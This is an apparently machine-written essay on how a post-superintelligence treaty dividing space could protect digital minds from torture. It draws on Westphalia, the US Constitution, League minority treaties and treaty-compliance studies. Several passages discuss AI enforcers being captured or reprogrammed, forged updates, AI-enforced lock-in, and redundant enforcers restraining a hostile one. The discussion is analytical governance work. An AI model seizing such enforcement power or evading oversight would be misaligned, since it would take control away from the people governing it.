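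A rule could require two of the three enforcers to agree before entering a territory over suspected cruelty. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If each enforcer makes a false accusation in 1% of cases, at least two will agree on a false one in only about 0.03%. This assumes their errors are independent, but enforcers designed by the same engineers might share more flaws than the engineers realised. The three would also need to be able to restrain one another if one turned hostile.

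This follows Forethought's suggestion that some rules don't need perfect enforcement. If 1,000 of a billion territories would otherwise become cruel, catching 99% of those 1,000 would leave ten cruel territories.

False alarms limit how aggressively the enforcer should search. If its first test wrongly flags one innocent territory in a thousand, it will flag about a million innocent territories along with the 990 cruel ones. The enforcer should therefore respond to an alarm by inspecting more closely, and shut nothing down until it has confirmed the violation.

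### What a captured enforcer is worth

Somebody might also deliberately take control of the enforcer. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that after superintelligence, a military and even a whole economy could in principle be aligned to a single person. It recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, and the same risk is another reason to want enforcers of different designs.

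Whoever rewrote the enforcer's code would control every colony, however few rules the enforcer had started with. A long list of rules makes such a takeover more dangerous mainly by making it harder to notice. If an enforcer that only guarded borders started shutting down schools, everyone would know that something was wrong. An enforcer that already policed cruelty could claim to have found cruelty in the schools, and the neighbours might believe it because structured transparency keeps the evidence secret. The parties could reduce this danger by requiring an independently built checker to confirm each violation.

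### Does one rule lead to another?

Opponents of the bans may fear that a rule against torture will lead to rules against meat, blasphemy and bad parenting. Powers do sometimes spread like this. A British law of 2000 regulated covert surveillance, and ministers usually defended it as a way to fight terrorism and serious crime. In 2008, officials in the town of Poole used it to follow a family for about three weeks to find out whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school.

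The Poole officials could decide for themselves what the power was for, but an enforcer with a fixed and exact list could not. A program that has forbidden torture for a thousand years is no more likely to start forbidding blasphemy, because it has no career to advance and its past decisions set no precedents for later ones. The parties could add a physical safeguard by giving the enforcer inspection equipment that can perform only the agreed tests. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing such narrow-purpose hardware in data centres to verify agreements about AI.

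The argument is stronger if the rules are vague. An enforcer told to prevent "cruelty" could begin by policing torture and later police how people keep fish, without any change to the rule's wording. The original programmers might even think it had read their instruction correctly.

The easier it is to amend the enforcer's mandate, the greater the danger that its power will grow. Surveillance built to enforce one ban makes the next one easier to enforce, and people who have accepted one rule about life inside a territory can no longer object to another simply because it is internal. A critic of Kokotajlo and colleagues sees a similar danger in their plan for AI on Earth, which makes AI training visible to other countries and lets a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decide which practices are unsafe. The critic objects that the plan mainly gives strong countries better information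 for using their strength, whereas a real agreement would limit what they may demand.

Making the mandate impossible to amend would stop rules from accumulating later, but it could increase the pressure to include more of them at the start. A devout party that might otherwise have waited to see how its neighbours behaved would know it had only one chance to get a ban on blasphemy. The other parties could refuse, but if they had already insisted on a torture ban, they would have to explain why the code should include their deepest convictions but not those of the devout. They could answer that a torture ban protects a victim who wants the pain to stop, while a blasphemy ban mostly protects the feelings of people who live somewhere else.

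## What past settlements show about protecting people inside borders

In 1555, the Catholic and Lutheran princes of the Holy Roman Empire made peace without banning either side's worship everywhere, even though each thought the other's close to blasphemy. The empire consisted of several hundred principalities, bishoprics and cities in central Europe under an elected emperor. Like the parties to a space settlement, the princes had to decide what a ruler could do to people in his own territory and whether outsiders could stop him. Later governments faced the same questions when they founded the United States, redrew Europe after the First World War and set up the United Nations.

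### Augsburg and Westphalia

The Peace of Augsburg was close to a boundary-only mandate with a right to leave. According to German History in Documents and Images' translation, *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, no ruler could attack another over religion, urge another ruler's subjects to convert, or protect those who converted. Each ruler could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his own territory and tell his subjects to conform or leave. Those who left could take their families and sell their property, but first had to pay any taxes they owed and a "reasonable sum" for release from serfdom. The peace excluded everyone who was neither Catholic nor Lutheran.

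The Peace of Augsburg held until the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, according to the encyclopedia entry *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*. The Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) traces the war to the Catholic Ferdinand II's attempt to impose religious uniformity, and puts the deaths at nearly 20% of Germany's population. The first rebels were Ferdinand's own subjects, Protestant nobles in Bohemia. Foreign armies then joined the war.

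A ruler's treatment of his subjects could endanger his neighbours, which gave them a selfish reason to care about it. In space, an enforcer that kept foreign armies out would remove this reason.

The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Scholars of international relations often treat it as the origin of a system in which sovereign states leave one another's internal affairs alone, but *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (Osiander 2001) disputes this. The treaty (text in German History in Documents and Images) gave rulers less power over their subjects' religion than the Peace of Augsburg had. Lutherans who had worshipped in a Catholic territory at any time in 1624 could continue to worship there in the same way. Other Lutherans under Catholic rulers, and Catholics under Lutheran ones, could pray at home, attend public services nearby and send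 their children to schools of their own faith abroad. Rulers could not exclude them from guilds, hospitals, inheritances or churchyards. The treaty gave Calvinists similar rights but allowed no other religion in the Empire.

The 1624 benchmark let courts settle disputes without deciding whose religion was true. They only had to find out who had worshipped where in that year, which neighbours could testify to. The rule was easy to apply but arbitrary, since it did nothing to restore public worship to a congregation that soldiers had driven out in 1623. It also largely spared the most powerful ruler, the emperor. Exiles from his Austrian lands could return only if they obeyed the laws there, and many did not get their confiscated property back.

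Every signatory had to defend the treaty. If three years of peaceful efforts failed to settle a complaint, the others had to help the injured party. Patrick Milton argues in a 2023 book that this made intervention more likely, because it gave France and Sweden a standing legal reason to enter the Empire's territories. According to Close's 2024 review of the book, princes also intervened in one another's lands to carry out court judgments. They did so most often in small territories, usually through a commission rather than an army, and with mixed success.

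In 1719 the Catholic ruler of the Palatinate took over the main Calvinist church in Heidelberg and banned the Calvinists' catechism. Protestant rulers retaliated against their own Catholic subjects, and Prussia closed a Catholic church at Minden. The Calvinists got their church back in 1720. *The Early Eighteenth-Century German Confessional Crisis* (Milton, 2016) examines how courts and diplomats helped calm the dispute.

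In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg expelled some 20,000 Lutherans, as German History in Documents and Images records. The treaty gave people in their position at least three years to leave, but the archbishop called them rebels and gave those without property eight days. Many found a home in East Prussia, which needed settlers after plague and war.

Despite these failures, the treaty governed the Empire's politics for more than 150 years, so protecting people inside a territory did not make peace between territories impossible. Augsburg offered less protection and lasted 63 years. We can't tell from two cases whether the protections caused the difference, especially since the rulers of 1648 had just seen how much damage another religious war would do.

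### What the American union cost

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* cites the United States Constitution as a reason for optimism about a compromise between the major powers. The states disagreed about matters as serious as the slave trade, but they all wanted a union and found terms they could accept.

The delegates of 1787 agreed partly by giving slaveholders much of what they wanted:

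- Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and nobody could amend that clause before then.
- Free states had to return people who escaped from slavery.
- Each state's seats in the House of Representatives depended on its free population plus three fifths of its slaves.
- The federal government would help states put down "domestic violence", which included slave revolts.

South Carolina reopened its slave trade at the end of 1803 and imported about 40,000 Africans before the federal ban took effect. The three-fifths rule gave the slave states 47 House seats in 1793, instead of the roughly 33 they would have had if only free people had counted. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 paid the official hearing a case $10 if he sent the accused back to slavery and $5 if he let them go. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860, and the Civil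 War then killed between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers.

Whether the union was worth these terms depends on what would have happened without it. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia threatened to stay out if the Constitution banned the slave trade. A separate southern country might have imported slaves long after 1808 and kept slavery long after 1865, when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it. But the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wanted the North to leave the union because he thought northern support kept slavery going. If the free states had never joined the slave states, they would have had no duty to return fugitives or suppress revolts.

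The US Constitution's compromise over slavery worked for the people who negotiated it, in that it held for seventy years. Enslaved people made up about 18% of the population in 1790 and had no say in it. An agreement dividing space could succeed in the same way if its parties kept the peace, even if most of the inhabitants were enslaved.

The fugitive clause also made free states help enforce slavery, not just tolerate it elsewhere. A settlement could do the same by accident if its enforcer protected property and some territory's law treated digital minds as property. An escaped mind would then count as stolen goods, and the enforcer might have to send it back. Even parties that reject a ban on slavery could agree that the enforcer should never return an escaped mind. That rule would not interfere with any owner's territory, and Kukathas's Federation of Liberty already includes it.

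### Minority treaties that bound only some states

After the First World War, the victorious powers created or enlarged several states in eastern Europe and left millions of people as minorities in them. According to the United Nations' *The International Protection of Minorities Under the League of Nations* (1947), seventeen states or self-governing territories eventually promised to protect such groups. Most did so in return for territory or admission to the League, while the defeated states had to accept the terms in their peace treaties. The governments promised minorities equal treatment and the right to use their own languages and run their own schools. Germany was the only great power among them, and its promise covered only part of Upper Silesia, for fifteen years. Proposals to put minority protection into the League's Covenant failed, according to Steiner's *The Lights that Failed*.

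Minorities could petition the League of Nations, but their petitions counted only as information. A committee of Council members tried to settle the complaints that officials accepted. If a complaint reached the full Council, the accused state could block any action, because it had a vote and decisions had to be unanimous. The Council therefore relied on persuasion and never gave orders. Between 1929 and 1939 the League received 585 petitions and accepted 338. The annual number of petitions fell from 204 in 1930–31 to four in 1938–39, even though minorities in Europe then had more to fear than ever.

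The states that had made these promises resented being singled out. They proposed several times that every League member accept the same duties, but the other members refused. In September 1934 Poland announced that it would stop cooperating until a general system existed. Two months later, a British member of parliament asked what the government would do about this, given the many petitions from Ukrainians and others in Poland (Hansard, 1934).

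Iraq promised to protect its minorities in 1932, and the following year its army massacred at least several hundred Assyrian Christians around Simele. The United Nations account is therefore too generous in concluding that no minority suffered a regime of persecution. It attributes this absence of persecution more to political conditions than to the League's procedure.

There is better evidence for the treaties in Upper Silesia. In 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish man who had lost his job there under the Nazis, petitioned the League. The German government agreed that its anti-Jewish laws broke the treaty and suspended them in the region until the treaty expired in 1937. The laws stayed in force in the rest of Germany, where no such treaty existed. The treaty's clear wording helped, but the Nazi government was also still weak enough in 1933 to care about its reputation.

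A space settlement could avoid the unequal treatment that Poland complained about, because every party would receive new territory and could accept the same duties in return. States bound by the League's treaties also complained that hostile neighbours used accusations of mistreatment as propaganda. An enforcer that inspected every territory itself would depend less on accusations from rivals.

### The United Nations and enforcement by whoever is willing

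Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement measures by the Security Council, which can act when it finds a threat to peace. The UN's 193 members have also made promises about conduct inside their borders.

| Agreement | What it covers | Participation | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
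| Genocide Convention (1948) | Acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group | 153 parties by 2025 | National courts, the International Court of Justice and UN bodies |
| Convention against Torture (1984) | Torture involving public officials | About 175 parties by 2025 | National courts, which must prosecute or extradite suspects, and an expert committee that cannot compel states |
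| Responsibility to Protect (2005) | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity | A pledge by UN members, not a treaty | The Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto action |

Cambodia joined the Genocide Convention in 1950, but the Khmer Rouge still killed well over a million people there between 1975 and 1979. Vietnam's invasion ended the killing, but the UN General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave and, for more than ten years, let the Khmer Rouge, or a coalition that included them, keep Cambodia's seat. In Rwanda in 1994, two weeks after the genocide began, the Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force from about 2,500 to 270. At least half a million people died in about a hundred days.

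The Responsibility to Protect doctrine was meant to prevent further mass atrocities. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and a NATO-led air campaign helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China objected that the campaign had gone beyond its mandate. Later that year they vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against its people. The UN has estimated that ten years of war in Syria killed more than 300,000 civilians.

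Governments sometimes enforce the ban on torture. Belgium won a case requiring Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad. A special court in Senegal convicted him of torture and other crimes in 2016, but he had been out of power since 1990. Amnesty International said in 2014 that it had reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years.

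Victims of these crimes get help mainly when a state strong enough to intervene has a reason to do so and no permanent member of the UN Security Council objects. An enforcer present in every star system would not need a willing neighbour or a vote, unless the parties had given the strongest among them a veto.

### Rawls's short list

The philosopher John Rawls defended a short list of basic human rights in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined representatives of different peoples choosing rules for their relations without knowing how large or powerful their own people was. He thought they would choose independence and non-intervention, but also a duty to honour these rights. They include the means of subsistence, personal property, freedom from slavery and forced labour, some liberty of conscience, and protection from mass murder and genocide. They do not include democracy or equal religious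 liberty.

Rawls illustrated this with Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims may hold high office. It tolerates other religions, consults its people and does not attack its neighbours. He held that liberal peoples should treat it as an equal, because trying to make it liberal would deny it respect and the chance to reform itself. But such a society must let dissenters emigrate and help them leave. In Rawls's terms, a state that violates basic human rights is an "outlaw", and the rule against intervention no longer protects it. Other peoples may condemn it, impose sanctions on it and, in grave cases, use force.

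Rawls's view is therefore close to universal bans with a right to exit. Philosophers such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge objected that his representatives speak for peoples rather than individuals. A woman who did not know whether she would be born into Kazanistan's Muslim majority or a minority might insist on more protection. The objection is stronger for digital minds. Representatives of territories might agree to permit the simulation of Cannae, but hardly anyone would agree if they had to consider being one of the Romans who die in it.

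### Do demanding treaties lose members?

States usually keep their treaties, often without any threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that this happens because most treaties require little of states. They compare the evidence to a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes after its rehearsals are cut, which could mean that rehearsals don't matter or that the orchestra has switched to easier music. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it, and argue that deeper treaties need heavier punishments.

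Suppose cheating gains a state *g* once, cooperation is worth *v* in each period, and a benefit counts for 95% as much if it comes one period later. If the other state responds to cheating by ending cooperation forever, the cheater loses *v*(0.95 + 0.95² + ...), or 19*v*. If cooperation stops for only two periods, the cheater loses about 1.85*v*. Deeper treaties increase *g* faster than *v*, so they need longer punishments to deter cheating.

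Downs and colleagues work through an example in which two states start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

This kind of punishment works badly for rules that protect inhabitants. Retaliatory tariffs hurt the state that cheated, but when Prussia closed the Catholics' church in Minden, it mainly hurt those Catholics, who had done nothing to the Calvinists of Heidelberg. A party that answered torture abroad by torturing its own inhabitants would only add victims. Distance weakens retaliation further by delaying it. At the discount rate in the example, if each period is a year, a punishment that arrives after a century counts for about 0.6% as much as an immediate one. Compliance would not depend on retaliation if an enforcer were already present in each territory.

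Even with better enforcement, parties would still have to be persuaded to sign. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties to test whether demanding ones attract fewer members. They found that more specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Offering members assistance increased participation substantially, and dispute settlement procedures tended to increase it too. They conclude that policymakers need not always weaken a treaty to get more members.

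For a space settlement, this suggests that exact wording may deter more parties from signing than inspection does, and that offering reluctant parties extra galaxies may persuade some of them to sign. But no environmental treaty has an enforcer that can overpower its members, so the result is weak evidence of how states would react to one. The data also leave out treaties that failed during negotiations because their terms were too demanding.

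*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* reports Gilligan's (2004) argument that an agreement can be demanding without losing members if they may set their policies at different levels. It also reports that the few studies comparing treaties have found little sign of a conflict between depth and membership. In a trade agreement, for example, reluctant states can make smaller cuts than the others. Parties to a space settlement could likewise contribute different amounts to a refuge for people who leave their territories. A ban on torture offers no such flexibility, because a party that promised only to torture less would not be accepting the ban.

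### Do human rights treaties change what governments do?

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over about forty years in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). She examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties usually had better records than those that had not. But after she accounted for other differences between countries, ratification was not associated with better conduct and was sometimes associated with worse. She suggested that governments may ratify treaties to express support for a principle, and that doing so can reduce the pressure on them to follow it.

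Her results may partly reflect how researchers measure abuse. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter and better informed, so the same conduct scored worse than it would have earlier. When he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture tended to show more respect for human rights than countries that had not.

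In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons studied six major treaties and tried to separate the effect of ratifying them from governments' reasons for ratifying. She found that treaties helped most in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy, where citizens could use them to organise, lobby and sue. Citizens of stable dictatorships had little chance of succeeding, and those of stable democracies often had other protections already.

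The soldiers at Cannae could do none of these things. If Simmons is right about why human rights treaties work, a treaty for digital minds would do little unless an enforcer or an outside advocate acted for them.

### When someone enforces every promise

States sign human rights treaties expecting little enforcement, which is the biggest difference between these cases and a space settlement enforced by an AI. The Soviet Union ratified the Genocide Convention in 1954 but refused to let other states take it to the International Court of Justice without its consent, and the United States made a similar reservation when it ratified in 1988. Both accepted the principle in public, but that doesn't show they would have let a superintelligence apply it to them. The Convention against Torture's 175 parties are therefore weak evidence for the clause model's example acceptance rate of 99%.

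In 1998, the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that when states expect to live with an agreement for a long time, they have more reason to keep it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms before signing. Both effects would be especially strong for a settlement meant to last billions of years. A party might delay the talks for decades over a single word, though the danger of war could push it to settle sooner.

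Reliable enforcement would make some promises easier to accept. A government might refuse to free its slaves while it suspects its rivals will keep theirs and grow richer. It could agree more readily if an enforcer freed everyone's slaves on the same day. Enforcement helps less if the government wants to keep its slaves whatever its rivals do.

An enforcer would also apply the unjust parts of an agreement as reliably as the just ones. The American census of 1850 counted about a thousand people who had escaped from slavery in the previous year. An enforcer that held the states to every word of the Constitution, including the fugitive slave clause, would have sent them all back. If it had also enforced the federal ban on importing slaves, in force since 1808, it would have stopped the *Clotilda*, which brought about 110 captives from West Africa to Alabama in 1860.

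## Whether protections can be added later

Mistakes in a treaty do more harm when its enforcer never misses a violation, which is a reason to keep the first version short. The parties could agree on the boundaries now and add bans on torture and slavery later, after they had thought longer and understood the questions better. More parties might sign, and nobody would have to write a code for every future mind with today's moral knowledge. But this would protect the inhabitants only if the parties could still add the bans later and still wanted to.

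People have corrected bad divisions before. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* argued that early claims to space would do little harm, because Spain and Portugal often renegotiated their treaty dividing the Americas and the rest of the world almost completely ignored it. But England and France could ignore the treaty only because nobody was strong enough to hold them to it, and an enforcer would have kept them out. Even that weak treaty had lasting effects. According to *Carving up the future*, it is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. It also exempted only land under Christian monarchs, so it did not protect the people already living in the Americas.

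### Sending a ban after the probes

Forethought suggests that if everyone voted for a new prohibition, the enforcers in every star system would change their policy. They could also receive warnings, for instance if somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe.

A radio message can overtake a very fast probe. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 25,000 years after a message sent on the same day. The parties could therefore launch the probe, reflect for 20,000 years, and get a torture ban to Andromeda before anyone lived there. If the probe travelled at 99.99% of the speed of light, they would have only about 250 years to reflect. For a colony four light years away, they would have about two weeks, even with the slower probe.

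Distance is a bigger problem once the colonies exist. If a ruler in Andromeda invented a form of cruelty that no rule covered, the news would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and a new ban would take just as long to arrive. Victims whose minds ran a million times faster than human brains would experience the five-million-year wait as five trillion years.

A ban sent too late would never reach the most distant territories. Light that leaves Earth today will never arrive at a galaxy now more than about 16 billion light years away, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying more galaxies past that limit.

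An enforcer that accepts updates must also recognise false ones. Forethought warns that if the code is too easy to change, rogue actors may alter it. For example, a ruler in Andromeda might forge a message repealing the ban on torture. Checking with Earth would take five million years, so the enforcer there would need a way to verify the message locally. It would also need a rule for deciding who counts as a legitimate authority millions of years after its designers wrote that rule.

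### Who would vote for the ban

By the time the parties voted on adding a protection, some of them would be profiting from what it would ban. Slavery in the United States shows how this can block reform. Amending the Constitution requires the agreement of three quarters of the states, and in 1860 slavery was legal in 15 of the 33. If those 15 had stayed in the union and refused to give it up, an amendment abolishing slavery would have needed the support of 45 free states, in a union of 60. Even today there are only 50 states. The Thirteenth Amendment succeeded in 1865 because the Confederacy had lost a war, and several of its former states ratified the amendment under governments formed after the defeat. An enforcer that kept the peace would have prevented that war, and slavery could not have been abolished this way.

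Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833 without a war, but Parliament paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. The historians who want to simulate Cannae might likewise accept two galaxies to give up the plan before they begin, but demand far more once they had built their economy and reputation on simulated wars.

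Changing who votes would not solve this. If each party has one vote, the simulated soldiers have none, and if each inhabitant has one, an owner can create as many loyal voters as his computers can run.

The hope that reflection will lead to better rules also assumes that people remain able to change their minds. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how they might lose that ability. Once people can edit their own minds, a religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would shake it. Others might make similar changes to prove their loyalty or because their neighbours expected it. Some of these preferences would be self-sustaining, since a believer could choose both to obey a teacher and to want to keep obeying. People who did not edit themselves could tell their AIs to keep them faithful. If even one such party had a veto, a million years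 of debate might not produce a ban that conflicted with its faith.

Death has also helped ideas change. Forethought mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may work the same way. But rulers who never aged would not be replaced, and even those who died could design successors who shared their values.

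A practice can become locked in even while people still have the power to end it. Forethought uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Lock-in can begin with modest steps. A government that is secure for ten years may use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure another forty. After ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, it would have ruled for more than 10,000 years. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each period, its chance of lasting that long would be about 60%.

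### Why a wrong ban might last as long as a missing one

The same technology could preserve a mistaken rule. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it authority over the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. Whenever the working copies changed through learning, the government could reload the original to check that their aims had stayed the same. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Rival states could enforce a treaty in a similar way. If the treaty banned all detailed simulations of human brains, the AI might still be preventing happy digital lives long after everyone agreed the ban was a mistake.

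Present moral judgement may be poor, so this is a serious argument for leaving rules out. But a mistaken ban on torture is usually easier to notice and correct than a missing one. Historians barred from simulating the battle of Cannae can complain in every generation, and they can keep their records and run the simulation in 10,000 years if the parties change their minds. The simulated soldiers cannot campaign for a ban, and a later ban does nothing for those who have already died in agony. This favours starting with a torture ban that the parties can repeal.

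The argument gives less support to a ban on whole classes of minds, because the people who would have lived happily in the simulated village do not exist and so cannot campaign to repeal the ban either. A party might also distrust a promise that the ban is provisional, since Forethought thinks a world that agreed only on minimal moral norms could slide from there into a much more thorough lock-in.

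### Ways to keep the rules open

Several proposals would avoid deciding everything at once. They differ most in what happens if the parties cannot agree, which will often be the case over billions of years.

| Mechanism | What a new ban requires | If the parties cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Votes sent to every enforcer (Forethought) | A vote, then time for the signal to travel | The old rules continue |
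| Amendment by consensus (*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*) | Consent of all the major powers | The old rules continue |
| Release of resources in stages (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | New terms for the next share | The next share could stay closed, but earlier territories keep their rules |
| Delayed departure (Forethought) | Agreement before launch | Nobody leaves |
| Rules that lapse unless renewed (Forethought) | Agreement now and again at each deadline | The ban ends |

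Voting and consensus rules both favour whatever the parties wrote down first. If they started with boundaries only, an owner who wanted to keep torturing people would only have to block agreement on new protections. Under a consensus rule, he could block agreement alone if he counted as a major power.

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman chose consensus for a watchman meant to keep the peace during a transition. He first tried to write something like a constitution for a world government, but decided to leave that to people in the future, who would have much wiser AI advisers. His watchman would let countries form such a government as long as nobody coerced them. One reader doubted that this postpones the large questions, because handing all force to a single superintelligence already takes power away from nearly everyone.

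The space plan of Kokotajlo and colleagues mentions distributing 10% of resources immediately, another 10% after a century, another 10% after a millennium, and so on. A critic of the epilogue's permanent inequality would instead release space by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and decide later who gets each further 1,000-light-year shell. They could then fix problems between rounds, which a single distribution does not allow.

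Releasing resources in stages would give the parties some leverage over owners. Suppose resources are released in ten equal rounds, and 20 parties share each round equally. After the first round, each party has 0.5% of all resources and expects another 4.5%. If a party had to accept a torture ban to receive the rest, refusing would mean giving up nine times what it already held. The leverage shrinks with every round, and it works only if the other parties are willing to withhold the remaining shares from a party that refuses.

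The timing also poses problems. If each interval were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth share would come after ten billion years, when the expansion of the universe would have carried most of the galaxies reachable today out of reach. Meanwhile, the first shell alone would contain roughly ten million stars, more than enough for suffering on an enormous scale. A reader of the critic's proposal also expected people to copy themselves to win the later rounds. The critic suggested treating all copies of a person as one claimant.

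While everyone is still in the solar system, the parties can hold a vote and update every enforcer within a day or so. Delaying departure by 10,000 years would extend this period and put only about two galaxies in every million out of reach, because the limit of what light from Earth can reach shrinks by about one light year per year. If that much reflection made the future even 0.01% better, the gain would be about fifty times the loss.

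Waiting has another drawback besides the loss of galaxies. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out that living on other worlds would help humanity survive disasters confined to one planet. Settling the rest of the solar system would provide some of that protection without sending probes to the stars.

Making everyone wait would be hard. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A party that broke the agreement could therefore claim a great deal before anyone responded. Neyman's watchman would stop such launches and gradually "unlock" parts of space to claims, though Neyman has not worked out how.

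Governments could start with ordinary law. Forethought suggests adding a clause to new space treaties that makes travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Governments could also adopt a restriction that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. Such proposals might meet little resistance now, because most officials think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within the next few decades.

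Delaying the division of distant galaxies does not protect anyone in the solar system, though. Somebody could torture vast numbers of digital minds there while the parties were still reflecting, so the delay is a poor reason to postpone a local ban on torture.

Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorise them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's claim that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Jefferson based the number on mortality tables, which showed how long it took for half the adults alive at a given time to die. His calculation wouldn't work if people stopped dying. Madison replied that letting property laws lapse would cause violent struggles between people who wanted to restore the old arrangement and people who wanted a new one. The parties to a settlement might similarly prepare for war as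 the deadline for renewing their boundaries approached.

Temporary terms can help parties reach an agreement. Countries founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They began negotiating permanent terms after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. But Intelsat's members had a common interest in keeping the network going, whereas a ruler waiting for a torture ban to lapse would gain by letting the talks fail.

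When the treaty protecting Jews in Upper Silesia expired, the Nazi government had no wish to renew its protections. If a torture ban had an expiry date, its opponents could likewise block its renewal, a veto they would not have if the ban continued by default.

Even choosing the deadline is difficult. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do 20 million years of thinking in 20 calendar years. Forethought mentions measuring time by computation instead of years, but a party that disliked a rule could then run useless programs to make the rule expire sooner. A 20-year deadline would also be too short for territories more than ten light years away, because a proposal could not reach them and their votes get back in time.

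The parties could choose a different default for each rule. A ban on inflicting extreme pain on unwilling people could continue until a large majority voted to repeal it, because wrongly letting it end would be hard to undo. A ban on all detailed brain simulations could lapse unless renewed, because it might be preventing a great many good lives.

### When the enforcers switch off

The settlement also needs a rule for when enforcement ends. Forethought suggests that the enforcers switch off once galaxies have lost contact. This makes sense for preventing conquest between galaxies, since no fleet could cross the gap. But star systems within one galaxy could still attack one another, unless they were strong enough by then to defend themselves, and nobody would be left to stop a ruler from torturing the inhabitants of his own system.

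Since most lives may come after the enforcers switch off, a torture ban might protect very few people. If 99.9% of all lives came later, even a perfect ban would cover just one life in a thousand. A galaxy that had lost contact could never receive another update, so its inhabitants would have to rebuild any protection they wanted.

The enforcers could instead give up only the jobs that no longer mattered. For example, they might stop collecting taxes for shared projects between galaxies but continue to prevent torture. This would preserve the protection but also continue the surveillance, including of people who had done nothing wrong and never would.

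### Asking the AIs about ethics first

Some people would rather answer the moral questions before dividing anything. One reader of Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that AIs able to define torture could soon work out the rest of ethics. That reader wanted the delegates, before negotiating, to ask the AIs what the ideal intergalactic civilisation would look like, given humanity as the starting point.

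The authors agreed that people should mostly be handing such problems to the AIs by that stage. But they conceded that making AIs good at philosophy may be very hard, and that they should have thought and written about it more carefully. They hope Plan A would give many people years of access to AIs of roughly human ability, and that these people would make progress on the problem in that time.

Even a correct answer might not settle the dispute, because the delegates would have trouble checking it. A computer can verify each step of a mathematical proof, but there is no comparable test for a claim about how to live. A delegate whose AI told him his religion was false might conclude that somebody had tampered with it. If every party brought its own AI and the AIs disagreed, the parties would have to bargain again.

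Knowing whose values stand up to scrutiny could also make bargaining harder. Before anyone asks the AIs, each party is unsure about its own values, so it has a reason to accept protections for whoever turns out to lose. Afterwards, a party that the AIs had vindicated might see no reason to compromise. But delegates who sign without asking may give away something without understanding its value, as the other great powers would have done in 1700 if they had let England have the Milky Way in exchange for Canada.

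The parties could reduce both problems by first agreeing on a few protections and a ban on launches, then asking the AIs about ethics before dividing distant space. They would still need boundaries, and somebody to keep the peace on Earth while they waited.

### Acting on what humanity would want

A more radical alternative is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. A superintelligence would act on what people would want after learning and thinking more, wherever those wishes agreed, rather than uphold a treaty. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* discusses the idea as a possible guide for a founding document for superintelligence, alongside the "long reflection", in which humanity would think for a long time before making irreversible choices.

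Under this scheme, the parties would not need to sign a ban on torture. If nearly everyone would oppose torture after enough thought, the AI would prevent it everywhere. If people's considered wishes included having their own territories, the AI could still divide the cosmos. It would also be less likely to preserve its builders' prejudices.

One defender of the AI 2040 plan wanted rules that a reader could recognise as reasonable from a single paragraph, and thought a division came closer to that than a plan based on people's extrapolated wishes. A farmer or a president can understand a promise that each party gets certain galaxies and nobody may invade, but neither could predict their own extrapolated wishes. This would also make it hard for a party to tell whether a rival had rigged the result. The designers would have to choose how long the imagined people think, which arguments they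 hear first, and what happens when their wishes conflict. Each choice might change the result, so the parties could end up fighting over these settings instead of galaxies.

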